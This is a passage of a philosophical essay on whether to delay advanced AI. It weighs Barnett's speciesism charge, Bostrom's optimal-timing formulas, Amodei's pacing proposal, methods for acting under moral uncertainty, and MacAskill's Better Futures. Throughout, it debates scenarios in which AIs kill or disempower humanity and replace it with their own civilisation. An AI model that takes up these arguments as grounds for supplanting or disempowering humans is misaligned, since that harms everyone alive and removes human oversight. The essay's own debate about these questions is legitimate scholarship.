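Harm to living people is hard to fit into the model because its weight depends on how large a future the number 1 stands for. If it stands for Sagan's 500 trillion people, killing 8 billion removes less than 0.002% of the human future. If it stands for another thousand years at today's population and 80-year lifespans, that future contains about 100 billion people, and the killing subtracts roughly 0.08. That loss is enough to make waiting better when $s = 10$. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be killed will say that the deaths don't belong in this sum, and that no value of $s$ could justify them.

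### Does the case for delaying AI depend on favouring humans?

Many people who want to delay advanced AI argue that extinction would destroy an astronomically valuable future, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. Matthew Barnett, in *The standard case for delaying AI*, thinks this argument only looks utilitarian. An asteroid that kills everyone ends civilisation, but AIs that kill or disempower us may go on to build their own civilisation across the galaxy, and a utilitarian should count the welfare in it. Anyone who treats the two cases alike has to assume that an AI civilisation would be worth little. Barnett finds that people rarely defend this assumption, and he suspects that they really care about the survival of the human species as a category.

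Barnett says human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. He also accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for instance by arguing that AIs won't be conscious or will cause immense suffering. But he objects that the usual case for delay doesn't include such an argument.

One commenter replied that Barnett was the one making the strong claim, by treating the two civilisations as comparable, and that we don't know whether AIs will have any moral value. Barnett answered that economic pressure will make AIs more like persons, with complex preferences, and that his argument requires only that a large number of them matter morally. The commenter reasonably doubted, on utilitarian grounds, that acting like an agent is enough to have preferences that count.

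Others objected that AIs won't share our values, and Barnett asked whose values these were. He calls the people alive today "shumans" and points out that they will all normally die and be replaced by people with somewhat different values, so replacement by AI might not be much worse. The best answer in the discussion came from a commenter who argued that successive human generations share genes and culture, so our values are far closer to our grandchildren's than to an arbitrary AI's. Barnett replied that AIs trained on human writing won't be arbitrary. The commenter also argued that we have inherited obligations to the next generations and have no right to trade away their influence. This second argument isn't utilitarian, so Barnett could accept it and still be right about the label.

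A better utilitarian reply is that delay doesn't require an AI civilisation to be worthless, only somewhat worse in expectation. Suppose it would be worth 90% as much as a human one. With 500 trillion future people at stake, cutting the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would still be worth 500 billion lives, over sixty times the number of people alive today. (With Thorstad's correction for an extinction risk of 1% per century, it would be worth about 495 million lives, roughly as many as die worldwide in eight years.)

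Barnett's strongest defence is that we have no evidence whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, so he thinks we should suspend judgement. But there is some evidence that could favour one over the other. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the kinds of minds a civilisation creates may matter much more than how many it creates. Some humans reflect on what is good and spend large sums trying to bring it about, and the commenter expects the share of wealth spent this way to grow. We don't know whether AIs would do the same. If they wouldn't, a human future has an advantage that doesn't depend on species.

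There would be a case for delay even if AI and human civilisations had the same expected value. Suppose a human civilisation is worth 1 and an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. If we could find out which, we would choose the AIs when they were worth 2 and ourselves when they were worth 0, for an average of 1.5. Even with a 20% chance of extinction while we investigated, waiting would be worth 1.2 on average, compared with 1 for choosing now. Barnett could fairly reply that we might not learn anything from a particular pause, but utilitarians would still have a good reason to delay if we would.

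Some people accept the charge. The first commenter readily said that he valued human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Someone could hold this view on the basis of Cohen's conservative valuing, without thinking that human DNA gives a person's interests more weight.

### What delay costs people alive now

In the earlier essay, Barnett compared three moral perspectives on unaligned AI and found that only one, concern for preserving the human species, gave a clear reason for a significant delay. He thinks delay would harm people alive today because advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing. In the discussion of *The standard case for delaying AI*, he supposes that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and that a ten-year pause would halve it. If about 68 million people die each year and AI could have saved them, the pause would result in 680 million deaths,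 or 8.3% of the world's population, while reducing the risk by one percentage point.

The commenter he was answering agreed that, if future people don't matter morally, a pause has to cut the risk by about one percentage point per year to be worthwhile, but expected it to cut the risk by more. The commenter also said he was in his mid-twenties and unlikely to die of natural causes soon, so slowing down suited him personally.

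Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the same trade-off in detail, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and $x$ is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when

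$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure doesn't show that such a gamble would be acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubled or ended at once. His later models allow for this, and also for the chance that waiting makes AI safer. In the simplest of them, the expected years of life from launching after $t$ years are

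$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\frac{1-P(t)}{m_1}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), $m_1$ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and $P(t)$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The first term is the life people get while waiting, and the second is what they can expect from the launch if they live to see it. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months when the risk falls by a tenth each year and about two and a half years when it halves each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is more than nine years.

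These results depend heavily on the death rate. An annual rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it would mean about 205 million deaths a year. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. His formula therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three. With a rate of 0.75%, the best delay in the first example rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less once we account for death rates rising with age.

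In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of something going seriously wrong could fall greatly if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used that time to advance alignment. The table applies Bostrom's formula to a two-year delay.

| Risk if we launch now | Risk must fall below (death rate of 2.5%) | Risk must fall below (death rate of 0.75%) |
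|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 2% | No reduction is enough | 0.7% |

With the realistic death rate, cutting the risk by a third in two years would justify the delay at every starting level of risk except 2%. So if Amodei is right that the extra time would reduce the risk "greatly", people alive today should usually want the delay, even if they give no weight to future generations.

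Amodei's proposal would also lead to less loss of life than the table shows. By pacing, he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so, without halting training or technical progress. Existing systems could keep helping medical researchers in the meantime, so some of the people Bostrom's model counts as lost would live.

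Amodei and Bostrom agree about when extra time is most useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because AI systems were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once people can study the real system. He recommends moving quickly towards that point and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he warns that a badly designed pause could drive development underground, strengthen military projects or become a permanent ban, and he says that his models don't by themselves support any policy.

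In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's own first step is far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six such waits would total twelve weeks, far less than a year or two. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, so it may get longer.

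In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper expects people to cite its surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration and ignore its disclaimers. The critic also points out that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

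Bostrom partly anticipates this. He thinks that young people's concern for their grandparents might balance old people's concern for their grandchildren. The wish that humanity should continue is harder to balance. People save little for distant generations, but this is poor evidence that the wish is weak, since saving more would hardly improve humanity's chances of surviving. If the wish is as strong as Scheffler's infertility case suggests, people alive now have a reason for caution that the formula omits.

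Counting future people usually favours a much longer wait. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse timing from this impersonal perspective too, but left it for later work that might never be done. An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the risk humanity faces each year without it. If other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, waiting another year is worthwhile whenever it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. For people alive now, the threshold was nearer one point. The essay still finds that a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, because the other risks add up over a long wait. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

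### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Nobody knows whether to count only existing people, all future people or something else. One response is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true, but then someone who was 51% sure that only existing people matter would ignore the 49% chance of being wrong, however much was at stake.

Another response is to treat moral theories like uncertain predictions, multiplying the value that each theory gives an action by your confidence in the theory and adding up the results. Suppose you are 90% confident in a person-affecting view and 10% confident in the total view. You are considering whether to rush the creation of a successor, which would add a one-point risk of killing everyone alive. On the person-affecting view, this costs the equivalent of 80 million lives. On the total view, let's say, it gains the equivalent of a trillion.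 The sum is

$$0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000\text{ million} - 0.9 \times 80\text{ million} = 99{,}928\text{ million}$$

The view you thought was probably false determines the result. You would have to be more than 99.99% sure that it was false to change that.

This happens because the totals grow with the number of possible lives, while the harm on a person-affecting view is limited to what living people can suffer. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017) that this method pushes us towards the choices of the total view and critical-level views as the number of lives at stake grows, even if we give those theories little credence. Similarly, in the handover model, even a tiny chance of losing the successor outweighs everything else if $s$ is large enough.

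Theories other than the total view can also produce large numbers. If a successor civilisation would contain a great deal of suffering as well as happiness, a negative utilitarian might count the same handover as a loss of two trillion. If you give that theory the same 10% credence, the sum comes out strongly against rushing. The decision then depends on two theories you consider unlikely, and on guesses about how much digital minds would enjoy or suffer in the far future.

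The sum also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in every theory, but there is no obvious way to compare the value of creating a life on the total view with the value of saving one on a person-affecting view. We could rescale the theories so that each has equal influence before we weight them by credence. In the first example, the total view would then contribute $+0.1$ and the person-affecting view $-0.9$, so we shouldn't rush. But after rescaling, no theory can count one decision as more important than another, which seems wrong if billions of lives are at stake in one and a dozen in the other.

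A third method is to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is, and to let the delegates bargain. The advantage is that a theory can't win simply because it assigns enormous value to some outcome. A reply to the critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that the person-affecting stance might form one caucus in such a parliament, but denies that it is the correct view all things considered. Philosophers haven't agreed on rules for the bargaining, and the outcome can depend on which rules are used.

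The moral parliament's delegates could still get most of what they want. Believers in the total view care mainly about what can be done with the vast resources of space over millions of years, and a decade's delay would lose almost none of that value. Person-affecting delegates want better medicine soon, without gambling with the lives of people now alive. Those who value humanity conservatively want it to continue. A bargain could allow medical AI to advance quickly, keep people safe on Earth, and leave most of space to whichever minds turn out to be worth having. Negative utilitarians would demand strong protection against digital suffering before agreeing. They might still refuse, but with a small share of the seats they couldn't stop the others.

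This seems a more sensible way to decide about AI successors than adding up astronomical totals, because a mistaken handover may be impossible to undo. But delay also has a downside, since people who die during the wait can't take part in a later bargain. That is why the person-affecting delegates would insist on the medicine.

### Surviving and flourishing

So far we have assigned the human future a value of 1, as if we knew what it would be like. William MacAskill, who helped to develop longtermism, questions this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. He separates the value of the future into the chance that we survive and how good the future would be if we did. He argues that people concerned about the long term have focused too much on survival.

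In an example like his, suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, but the future would then achieve only 10% of the value it could have. The expected value is 8% of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The future's poor quality would therefore be 36 times as large a problem as extinction.

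In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a society could be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of the value available because of a single serious moral mistake. It might mistreat digital minds, for example, or use the resources of space for something nearly worthless. If the value of a future is the product of several factors, a civilisation that does half as well as it could on each of five factors achieves only about 3% of what was possible.

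This argument works best if value keeps rising in proportion to resources. Someone who thinks a few thousand years of happy, decent human life would be nearly as good as possible will think we are much closer to the target. MacAskill's comparison also measures the size of a problem but not how much anyone can do about it. Engineers know some ways to make pandemics less likely, but nobody has a tested method of making a civilisation better over a million years, and improvements made now may not last. MacAskill answers that advanced AI could let today's institutions or values become entrenched for a very long time, which would make people's choices around its arrival unusually important.

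Anyone persuaded by MacAskill and Moorhouse that human futures would probably be poor should lower $p$ as well as raise $s$. If humans would achieve only a tenth of what is possible, a successor that achieved all of it would be worth ten human futures, and at $s = 10$ in the original model, handing over at once was better than waiting. But a very good future would be hard for an AI to achieve too, and one that companies build in a hurry has no obvious advantage in avoiding moral mistakes. If $p$ fell from 0.3 to 0.1, handing over to a successor worth 10 would be worth 1.0 and waiting would be worth 1.52.

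Waiting is worth even more if people use the time to improve the human future. If they tripled its value, waiting in the original example with $s = 10$ would be worth 4.08 instead of 2.96, while handing over now would still be worth 3.0. Better institutions and wiser public debate might also help people recognise and build a good successor.

Improving the future can appeal to people who don't think adding happy lives makes the world better. Lenman can deny that it matters impersonally whether humanity lasts another million years, but whoever lives in those years will be helped or harmed by the world they inherit. So will digital minds, if any of them can feel.
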